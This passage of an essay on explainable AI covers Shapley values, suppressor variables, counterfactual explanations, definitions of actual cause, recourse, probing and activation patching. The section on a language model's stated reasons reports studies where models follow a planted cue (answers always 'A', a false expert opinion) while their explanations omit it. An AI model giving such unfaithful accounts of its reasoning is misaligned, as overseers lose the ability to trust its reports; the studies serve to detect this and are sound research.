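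This outcome was close to guaranteed, because in logistic regression the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so an input's interventional value is exactly the amount by which the log odds would change if someone set that input to its average. The experiment does confirm that conditional values are a poor guide to changing the model's output, but it doesn't show that applicants could follow the advice, because whether they could depends on upstream effects.

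To illustrate being true to the data, Chen and colleagues used real gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the patients' response to a drug by summing the activity of 40 genes picked at random from 1,000 and adding noise. They then trained a linear model with Lasso, a method that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, presumably because Lasso had dropped some of the 40 in favour of genes that correlate with them.

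The model here is only a means of finding the genes behind the drug response, so the result doesn't support using conditional values to explain why the model gave its output for one patient. Changing the model also helps. Chen and colleagues found that Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated inputs, already spreads the credit among them, so interventional values reflect the correlations better. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), a more recent paper on the same kind of problem, nevertheless uses conditional values and warns that interventional ones approximate them poorly.

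Chen and colleagues also suggest a use for crediting inputs that a model ignores. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs. If the excluded attribute had been race, an auditor could have used this credit to detect that the model was relying on stand-ins for race. They concede that an ordinary check of the correlations would do the same.

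Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the interventional one as dominant in recent work. The second claim seems right for software. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) develops a conditional method but notes that recent releases of widely used packages default to the interventional version. He calls the choice unsettled and says the two versions estimate different quantities. Readers who aren't told which version produced a list of Shapley values can't know whether a high score means that the network used the input.

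### Suppressor variables

X₂ raises a different difficulty from X₃ because it is a *suppressor variable*, an input that has no association with the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified model,

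glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where "diabetes" is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrates at one breakfast are unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. But a glucose reading of 125 is what one would expect from a diabetic who ate none, or from a healthy person who ate 100 units, so anyone interpreting the reading needs to know about the breakfast. Shapley values based on conditional averages give high carbohydrate intake a negative score, since it explains away a high reading. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

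A suppressor can even have the largest weight in a model. In an example that Haufe and colleagues call Example A, the target Y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. X₁ is Y plus noise, X₂ is noise alone, and the two noises are correlated. Let *s*₁² and *s*₂² be the variances of the noises and *c* their correlation. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the best linear classifier has the weights

*w*₁ = 1/√(1 + (*c*·*s*₁/*s*₂)²)

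*w*₂ = −*w*₁·*c*·*s*₁/*s*₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, *c*·*s*₁/*s*₂ is about 1.01, so the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of X₁, the only input that carries information about the target. Guessing Y from the sign of X₁ is right about 87% of the time, and the classifier that also uses X₂ is right about 97% of the time, although X₂ alone is no better than chance.

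Haufe and colleagues think that such inputs should not count as important. They propose the *statistical association property*: a method may give an input non-zero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the target. Association is necessary for importance but not sufficient. Most popular methods lack this property. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for Example A and showed that both versions of SHAP give credit to the suppressor, as do LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance, which shuffles an input and measures how much accuracy drops. In the marked case of the three-input network, the interventional Shapley value gives *all* the credit to the suppressor.

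Researchers often test whether removing the inputs that an attribution method scores highest makes a model less accurate, and call methods that pass *faithful*. Removing a suppressor also makes the model less accurate, so a method that highlights it still passes.

Haufe and colleagues defend the property by pointing to how people use importance scores. A doctor may reject a sound model because its explanation highlights something unrelated to the disease, or a scientist may pursue a gene unrelated to the disease. They also consider a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be favouring one sex, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another input, such as a biased test score. The weight alone isn't enough to tell which.

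### Whether importance requires association with the target

The statistical association property is a reasonable safeguard for people who want to learn about the target. As a test of what explains an output, it gives the wrong answer about X₂, because the network adds X₂ to the sum and overwriting it with −1 flips the output. Haufe and colleagues say that interventions on X₂ in a similar example would not affect the model's output, but that is true only of upstream interventions, where X₁ adjusts.

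X₂ is also relevant in a statistical sense. Alone it gives no information about Y, but once X₁ = 0 is known, it determines Y completely. Wilming and colleagues point out this dependence themselves and say that models use it to improve their predictions. Martin and Haufe go further and concede that judging inputs one at a time is not enough. In their example, the target is the product of two independent inputs. If each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, neither alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Under the statistical association property, a network that multiplied them perfectly would have no important inputs.

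The property also refers to the target, although the explanation is meant to be of the output. This makes little difference for the best possible classifier. In Example A, the suppressor is independent of that classifier's output as well as of the target, because the classifier removes the noise as far as X₂ allows. But the difference can matter when a network makes mistakes. Suppose training had gone slightly wrong and the three-input network had weights 1, 2 and 0. Its output would be X₁ + 2X₂ = Y + X₂, which is 1 on average when X₂ is 1 and −1 on average when X₂ is −1. X₂ would still be independent of the target, so a method with the property would have to give it no importance, even though X₂ would cause the error in every output and someone debugging the network would want to know that.

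The same applies to features that were absent from a network's training data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira, Haufe and colleagues (2026) studied whether attribution methods highlight the parts of an image that carry information about the target. They reported that the methods mostly highlighted visually striking features, whether these were informative, a nuisance or absent from the training images. A striking feature that was absent from training has no association with the target in the training data, but it could still have changed the output, so highlighting it is not always a mistake.

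Methods that reject suppressors can still give high scores to inputs the model doesn't use. One of them, called Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how the two vary together. For the three-input network, it correctly gives X₂, which is unrelated to the target, a score of 0, but it gives both X₁ and the unused X₃ a score of 1. These scores describe the model as a whole, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single outputs of non-linear models.

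An alternative condition requires conditional dependence instead of association. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) ties an input's importance to whether the target still depends on that input once the others are known. The suppressors in Example A and the breakfast case would pass this test, but it handles redundant inputs badly. In the three-input network, any two inputs determine Y, so the third adds nothing once they are known, and all three fail.

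Martin and Haufe try to account for combinations of inputs without giving suppressors false credit. Their *cc-Shapley* values measure what an input reveals about the target when the other inputs are set by upstream intervention rather than observed. In the breakfast example, setting a patient's glucose would break its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates would no longer reveal anything about diabetes, and their score is zero. For the marked case of the three-input network, the values are 1/2, 0 and 1. They add up to 1.5, so they no longer divide the output's distance from the average. The values are also defined only in terms of the inputs and the target, so they would be the same for a network that ignored X₁ and for one that ignored X₃.

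## Counterfactual explanations and outputs with several sufficient causes

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling a refused loan applicant what would have got her the loan, which a list of attribution scores doesn't do. In the paper's example, the bank explains that it refused an applicant because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her a loan at £45,000. A *counterfactual explanation* of this kind gives new values for some of the inputs and states what the output would have been with those values and the other inputs unchanged.

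Many changes to the inputs would usually do, and Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let *x* be the actual input, *x*′ the altered one, *f* the network and *y*′ the desired output. The search solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ·(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The squared term penalises missing the desired output, and *d* is the distance between the two inputs. In practice, a program finds the best *x*′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to *y*′. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

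For the three-input network to output −1 instead of +1, X₁ + X₂ has to fall by 2. Changing X₃ would add distance without affecting the output, so the search leaves X₃ unchanged, in agreement with the input-level causal test. If *d* adds up the squared changes, the smallest change lowers X₁ and X₂ by 1 each, which gives the input −1, 0, 1, but this input can never occur. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes methods that accept only plausible inputs. Under that restriction, the nearest inputs with an output of −1 are −2, 1, −1 and 0, −1, −1, and both change X₃ even though the network ignores it.

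### Choosing a contrast and a distance

The desired output *y*′ makes the explanation contrastive. Suppose a model grants a loan to applicants with an income of at least 30 (in thousands) and a credit history of at least 2 years. It sends those who meet only one condition to a loan officer and refuses those who meet neither. An applicant with an income of 25 and a history of 1 year asks why the model refused her. If she wants to know why it didn't refer her to the loan officer, raising either number to its threshold would have been enough. If she wants to know why it didn't grant the loan, she would have needed to raise both.

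The distance matters as much as the contrast. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, with 0 as the average prediction. One white student had a prediction of −0.57. They asked what would have raised it to 0, and the answer depended on how they measured distance:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
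|---|---|---|
| (actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| squared changes | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| squared changes, scaled by each input's standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| absolute changes, scaled by each input's median absolute deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible. The search chose it because, without scaling, one point of grade average costs as much as one point on the exam, although exam scores vary far more between students. Wachter and colleagues prefer the distance in the last row because it tends to change few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to follow:

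*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an input's values and their median. All three answers describe the same network and student. The network's weights determine which changes would produce the desired output, but people have to decide which of those changes count as small.

### A refusal with two sufficient causes

Without the loan officer, the model refuses everyone with an income below 30 or a history under 2 years. The refusal of the applicant with an income of 25 and a history of 1 year is then *overdetermined*, meaning that several factors are each sufficient for it and removing any one alone would not change the decision.

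Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, which counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The applicant would still have been rejected with an income of 30 and a history of 1 year, or with an income of 25 and a history of 2 years, so both factors fail the test.

The statistical test gives the opposite result. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have only a low income, 10 have only a short history, 10 have both and 60 have neither. The model refuses the 40 with at least one of these factors, so the base rate of refusal is 0.4. The probability of refusal rises to 1 given either factor. Each factor is therefore statistically relevant, and neither screens off the other.

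The statistical test wrongly counted X₃ as relevant, although the network ignores it. Here the but-for test makes the opposite error by rejecting two inputs that the model uses, so no single input would count as a cause of the refusal. A counterfactual explanation works better because it can change both inputs at once.

### Halpern and Pearl's definitions of actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to repair the but-for test. They define an *actual cause*, the cause of one particular event, relative to a causal model: a set of variables with equations that fix how each depends on the others. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. In every version, X = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if:

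- X = *x* and the outcome both occurred;
- some change to X would have removed the outcome, given a permitted setting of other variables;
- no smaller part of X = *x* meets these conditions, if X stands for several variables.

The versions differ in the values they let other variables take. The 2005 definition allows values the variables did not actually have. As a safeguard, it requires the outcome to persist while X keeps its actual value, even if only some of those variables take their new values and any of the remaining variables are held at their actual ones. The 2015 definition lets other variables be held only at their actual values, so it does not need the safeguard.

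The 2005 definition allows the applicant's income to be tested with her credit history set to 5 years. The model would then refuse her with an income of 25 and grant the loan with an income of 30. The safeguard holds because an income of 25 leads to refusal whatever the history. Her income is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is her history. Under the 2015 definition, her history can only be frozen at 1 year, and no income would then get her the loan. Neither factor is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and Halpern calls each factor *part of a cause*. He says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

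The 2005 result fits ordinary speech better, but the 2005 definition can count too many things as causes. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the man survives. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of his survival because it would have saved him if there had been poison. Under the 2015 definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

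What counts as a cause under the 2015 definition also depends on which intermediate steps the causal model includes. Halpern shows this for a forest fire with two sufficient causes, and his construction also works for the loan. Suppose a program checks income first and looks at credit history only if the income is high enough. The model can then include a variable for "failed the history check after passing the income check", which is 0 for this applicant. If we hold that variable at 0 and raise her income to 30, the program no longer refuses her. Her income is therefore a cause by itself, and her history is not part of any cause. If the program instead ran both checks and refused when either failed, only the pair would be a cause. Input–output tests alone can't distinguish the two programs, because they give every applicant the same result. Applying the 2015 definition to a trained network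 may therefore require knowing how it computes its output.

### Sufficiency and necessity

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) starts from sufficiency instead. A *sufficient explanation* cites facts that guarantee the output, and a good one contains nothing superfluous. X = *x* rather than *x*′ is an actual cause if X = *x* belongs to a good sufficient explanation in which *x*′ could not replace *x*. An income of 25 guarantees refusal and an income of 35 does not, so the applicant's income of 25 rather than 35 is an actual cause. Her credit history is also an actual cause, as under the 2005 definition.

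The comparison with *x*′ matters because some facts are sufficient for an outcome but are poor candidates for its cause. Suppose a fire sets off sprinklers that put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building not to burn down. Beckers denies that the fire is a cause of this outcome, because having no fire would have guaranteed it even without working sprinklers.

He also wants explanations to state what people must not change. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so she qualifies. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are enough, she may feel free to spend 20,000 of her savings, which would reduce her total to 150,000 and lead the bank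 to refuse the loan.

Actual causes can be useful even when the output would have been the same without them. Suppose someone has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, and either alone is enough for approval. If she learns that her income being 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of her approval, she knows that if she takes a job paying 200,000, she can no longer spend all her savings and still count on being approved.

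Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn the two notions into scores. For a factor *c* and an output *y*,

sufficiency = P(output is *y* | *c* holds)

necessity = P(*c* holds | output is *y*)

Pearl had defined necessity differently, as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, among cases where both occurred. The scores for refusal among the 100 imaginary applicants are:

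| | Low income | Short history | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Necessity | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pearl's necessity | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |

A necessity of 0.75 means that three quarters of refused applicants had a low income, not that low income was 75% responsible for any one refusal. If an applicant fails both conditions and both of her inputs are known, Pearl's necessity is 0 for each factor.

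The probabilities also depend on the set of cases they are calculated over, which Watson and colleagues call the *context*. Over the four possible cases of the three-input network, X₃ = 1 has a sufficiency of 1 for an output of +1. If someone sets X₃ to 1 and draws the other inputs independently of it, its sufficiency drops to 1/2, the base rate. The same formula can therefore express a statistical test or a causal one, depending on the context.

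One of their experiments shows how much context can matter for a trained network. A film-review classifier correctly labelled the fragment "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. When placeholders replaced all the other words, "even" was enough for a negative label. But in the full fragment, replacing only "choose" with a placeholder made the label positive, although "even" was still there.

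### What else would have been different

The word "counterfactual" has more than one meaning. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes how its use differs between causal inference and explainable AI. Watson and colleagues note that people who explain models often apply it to any input that gives a different output, whether or not anything in the world could have produced that input.

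Even causal counterfactuals require a choice about what else would have changed. An *interventional counterfactual* keeps the background conditions as they were and overrides the law that normally fixes the altered variable. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises the alternative, which keeps the causal laws intact and traces the change back to different background conditions. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) looks for changes to the background conditions, ideally small ones.

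On the interventional reading, if X₃ had been −1, the other inputs would have stayed the same and the output would still have been +1. On the backtracking reading, X₃ would still have been a copy of Y, so Y would also have been −1. If X₂ was still 1, X₁ would then have been −2 and the output −1. X₃ therefore passes a backtracking test, as it passed the statistical one. Backtracking is a good way to imagine a realistic alternative case, but it can't show which inputs the network used.

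*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that a definition of actual cause can be stated with or without backtracking. Someone who calls a factor an actual cause therefore needs to specify which kind of counterfactual they mean.

### Changing the output and changing the outcome

People often want a counterfactual explanation so that they can act on it. The actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision are called *algorithmic recourse*. Karimi and colleagues argue that a correct counterfactual explanation can recommend the wrong actions, because changing one quantity in the world can change others.

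In their example, a bank grants a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The counterfactual explanations are that she would have qualified with a salary of $100,000 or with a balance of $30,000. But if people like her save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance:

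85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

She needs a raise of about 13%, not 33%. The advice can also fail altogether. A farmer might be advised to plant rice at a higher altitude to raise the predicted yield, but temperatures fall with altitude, so the prediction might stay the same. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of upstream interventions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest input.

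Their method still aims to change the model's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a reversed decision, from *improvement*, a change in the real state that the model predicts. An applicant may gain acceptance without becoming more likely to repay. In the three-input network, tampering with the instrument so that X₁ reads −2 makes the output −1, while the target Y remains +1.

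*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If many people do this, the model's predictions get worse, and the tactic may stop working once developers retrain the model. This is a good reason not to recommend opening the accounts, but if they raised an applicant's score, they still help explain why the model approved the loan.

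### Whether counterfactuals convey causal understanding

A review by Chou and colleagues argued that it was unclear whether counterfactual explanations tell people what caused a model's output. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, concludes that they do convey causal information, but not reliably all of it. He defines *partial* causal understanding as correctly identifying at least one cause of the output, and *full* causal understanding as identifying all of them and mistaking nothing else for a cause.

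When Wachter and colleagues explained the law school network's predictions using their preferred distance, the explanations for Black students changed their race to white and also changed their exam scores, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. The explanations for white students changed only their exam scores, so a white student who read only her own explanation could easily miss the role of race. Wachter and colleagues warn that leaving an attribute unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant.

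One suggestion is to offer several counterfactuals, which would fill in some of what a single one leaves out, but a reader still couldn't tell whether the list was complete. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation must also include a causal equation that supports the counterfactuals. For example, the refused applicant may know that an income of 30 and a history of 2 years would have been enough. She can't work out from this whether an income of 60 would have made up for her short history, but she could see from the rule that it would not.

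Buijsman would replace standard counterfactual explanations with ones built on such generalisations, while Baron would combine the two approaches. Baron also argues that an explanation must do more than satisfy its user, because people can feel they understand an output while having false beliefs about its causes.

That answer is convincing, but an explanation of a large network shouldn't have to provide full causal understanding, because almost every input is a cause of the score. A counterfactual that correctly identifies one important cause can still partly explain the score, provided nobody presents it as a complete explanation.

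### A language model's stated reasons

When a person asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the explanation comes from a further run of the network and may not identify what produced the original answer. Researchers can test the explanation by editing a factor in the prompt, checking whether the answer changes, and comparing the result with the stated reasons.

In an early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models often followed the pattern, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

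Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran a similar test on explanations that models give after answering. He ran each multiple-choice question with and without a preceding sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, three small models chose that option about 22% of the time without the sentence, and the sentence raised this rate by 68.3, 63.8 and 65.0 percentage points. When he asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models he tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

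The 22% matters because a model that would have chosen the wrong option anyway did not need the expert's opinion. Still, the increases imply that roughly three quarters or more of these three models' answers naming that option depended on the added sentence by the but-for test. The explanations therefore left out a major cause in most cases. The three models have only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger chatbots may behave differently. Eftekharizadeh also notes that an explanation might use the expert's opinion without mentioning it, and reading the text cannot rule this out.

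Testing a reason that a model does mention is harder if the answer is overdetermined. Suppose a chatbot applies the loan rule to the applicant with an income of 25 and a credit history of 1 year, and says it refused her because of her low income. Someone changes her income to 30, and the chatbot refuses again. The stated reason fails the but-for test, although a low income is enough for refusal under the rule. A fairer test would first change her credit history to 5 years and then compare the answers for incomes of 25 and 30, as the 2005 definition allows. If the chatbot refuses only at 25, its answers do depend on income in the way it described. But the test would still support the stated reason if the chatbot checks credit history first and considers income only when the history is long enough, even though income would then have played no part in this refusal.

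## Internal mechanisms: information a network contains and information it uses

To find out whether the chatbot used the applicant's income when it refused her, someone has to look inside the network.

A single layer can hold thousands of unlabelled activations, so researchers often begin with a *probe*, a small model they train to predict a property from a network's activations. To test for income, they would run the network on many applications, record one layer's activations for each, and train the probe to tell from them whether the applicant's income was low. They would then try the probe on new applications. If it did clearly better than always guessing the more common answer, the activations would contain information about income.

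The activations are statistically relevant to whether the income was low, since knowing them changes the probability that it was. But the later layers may not respond to this information. Suppose we gave the three-input network a hidden unit that copies X₃ and connected it to the output with a weight of 0. A probe could predict the target Y from that unit with 100% accuracy, yet changing the unit's value would not change the output.

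### Encoded information that goes unused

In 2020, two groups found similar cases in trained language networks. Those networks were far smaller than today's chatbots, so the figures are dated, but the difference the groups found between containing information and using it doesn't depend on size.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups for the tense of new sentences, which guessing would have gotten right half the time. In one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it might have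 helped.

Much of this information came from the *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network, which the researchers had taken from an earlier project. When they started from random embeddings instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance, though it did worse on networks with fewer units.

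A probe therefore cannot show that a network uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed deleting the property and observing the effect. They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on. They then trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to the step that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

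| | Start of a phrase | Coarse part of speech | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest label | 59.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| Probe | 85.1% | 92.3% | 76.0% |
| Word prediction, unedited | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Word prediction, property removed | 94.2% | 61.9% | 7.1% |
| Word prediction, random directions removed | 93.8% | 89.7% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases started, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word prediction. Removing the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) did much more damage than the random control, which is good evidence that BERT used it. The last column, for grammatical relations, is harder to interpret because deleting them required removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction.

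"Unused" in this test means unused after the layer that the researchers edited. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. The result also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT's input included the words it was naming. When the researchers hid those words, deleting the phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%.

Elazar and colleagues also hold that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. That follows only if the probe can extract the information at least as well as the network's later layers can, but Elazar and colleagues used probes that could detect only linear patterns.

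### Readable steps in latent reasoning

The same problem also arises with *latent reasoning models*, which carry out intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words. One such model, Coconut, feeds its internal state back in as the next input, and researchers call each of these states a latent thought. Its developers tested it on puzzles that require following links between made-up categories. They could read off several candidate categories at once from the early latent thoughts, but mostly those that led to the answer from later ones. They took this as a sign that the model explores several branches in parallel.

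Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a comparison model on the same schedule but replaced the fed-back states with fixed tokens, and found the same pattern. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the training schedule, the pattern reversed, while accuracy was still 96.0%, compared with 98.0% for Coconut. The feedback was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern.

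Skipping the latent thoughts altogether reduced Coconut's accuracy on the puzzles only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.8%. In a separate copy trained on school arithmetic, it reduced accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. The latent thoughts were readable in both tasks, but only the arithmetic model depended on them.

Removing something from a network is another but-for test, since it shows whether the network can do without it. But a network might use its latent thoughts when they are present and reach the answer another way when they are missing. To test for this, Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each latent thought to which the answer was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. Large amplifications changed answers on the puzzles, and the researchers concluded that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. However, the amplification result shows only that the later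 layers would respond to a much larger value, and the actual value could still have made no difference to the answer.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests the value that an activation actually had. For example, a language model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The score is the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento", and it is positive when the model favours "Austin". The scores here are invented.

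1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the Dallas prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations. The score is 3.0.
2. In the *altered run*, the model processes the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The score is −1.0.
3. In the *patched run*, the model processes the Oakland prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, or one layer's activations at one word, with the stored value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual. The score is 2.0.

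The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4 = 0.75

An effect of 1 means the patch completely restored the clean score, and 0 means it did nothing. Aswal and colleagues use a version that compares the model's probabilities for all possible next words instead of a single score. They divide the patched run's distance from the clean run by the altered run's distance from the clean run, then subtract the result from 1. The effect is negative if the patch moves the probabilities further from those of the clean run.

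The effects of different activations need not add up to 1, so an effect of 0.75 does not mean that the activation was responsible for three quarters of the answer. Suppose that two units, A and B, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run, and that the score is four times the larger of the two, minus 1. Patching the clean value of either unit alone into the altered run restores the score to 3.0, so each has an effect of 1. But setting only A to 0 in the clean run leaves the score at 3.0, because B is still 1. Patching clean values into an altered run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the output, while patching altered values into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary for it.

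Parts of a network can also matter only together. Aswal and colleagues found that, in the arithmetic task, patching one latent thought at a time had small effects, while patching all of them together restored more of the clean behaviour in Coconut than patching anything else.

The effect of a patch also depends on the altered run. We can see how much in the three-input network, where we patch the inputs because there are no hidden units. The clean run has inputs 0, 1, 1 and output +1. Two of the other possible cases have output −1, and either could serve as the altered run.

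| Altered run (X₁, X₂, X₃) | Effect of restoring X₁ | Effect of restoring X₂ | Effect of restoring X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Patching gives X₃ no credit even though its value differs from the clean value in both altered runs, so it avoids the statistical test's error about X₃. But X₁ gets all the credit in the first comparison and none in the second, where its value is the same in the clean and altered runs and restoring it changes nothing. A patching result on one prompt therefore explains only why the network produced that output rather than the output for the other prompt in the comparison.

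Researchers often average the effect over many prompts, but explaining why the model completed the Dallas prompt with "Austin" requires the effect on that prompt. Averaging the two rows above gives X₁ and X₂ an effect of 1/2 each, although neither has that effect in either row. Similarly, an average effect of 0.4 over a thousand prompts about capitals could mean 0.4 on every prompt, or 0.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The average describes how much a part of the network tends to matter for a kind of task, and it depends on which prompts the researcher included.

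An average effect can miss a real dependence as well as suggest a false one. When Aswal and colleagues skipped the latent thoughts in the model with the disturbed training schedule, its accuracy on the puzzles fell from 96.0% to 91.8%, so some answers must have depended on those thoughts. Patching the thoughts showed no effect on average, and Aswal and colleagues suggest this may be because they averaged over the whole dataset.

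### An attribution graph for one answer

Someone who patches activations has to decide in advance which parts of the network to test. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for proposing those parts and their connections for one prompt at a time (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*).

A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word's position to another, and ordinary layers of units, which process it at each position. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor basis for an explanation. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the ordinary layers' output using different units, called *features*. Training penalised inaccuracy and having many features active at once. The largest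 transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. People can often name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

Replacing the model's ordinary layers with the transcoder produces the *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

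A *local* replacement model is specific to a single prompt. It keeps the attention patterns fixed from the original run and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original model's. These error terms guarantee that its activations and output match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

An *attribution graph* describes the local replacement model's computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting them, and a feature's input is the sum of the strengths of the edges leading into it. The full graph can have millions of edges, so a program prunes it. With the usual settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of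 the behaviour the graph accounts for. Researchers then group related features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and used the Dallas prompt as their introductory example. As *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". If this is correct, it rules out the rival explanation that the model learned only that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin", without representing the state at all.

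### Checking the graph against the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test the graph by intervening on the original model. They change a feature's activation, often to the negative of its real value, add the resulting change to the original model's activations, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. For the Dallas prompt, Anthropic reports that replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This result is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had merely associated Dallas with Austin would not be expected to output California's capital.

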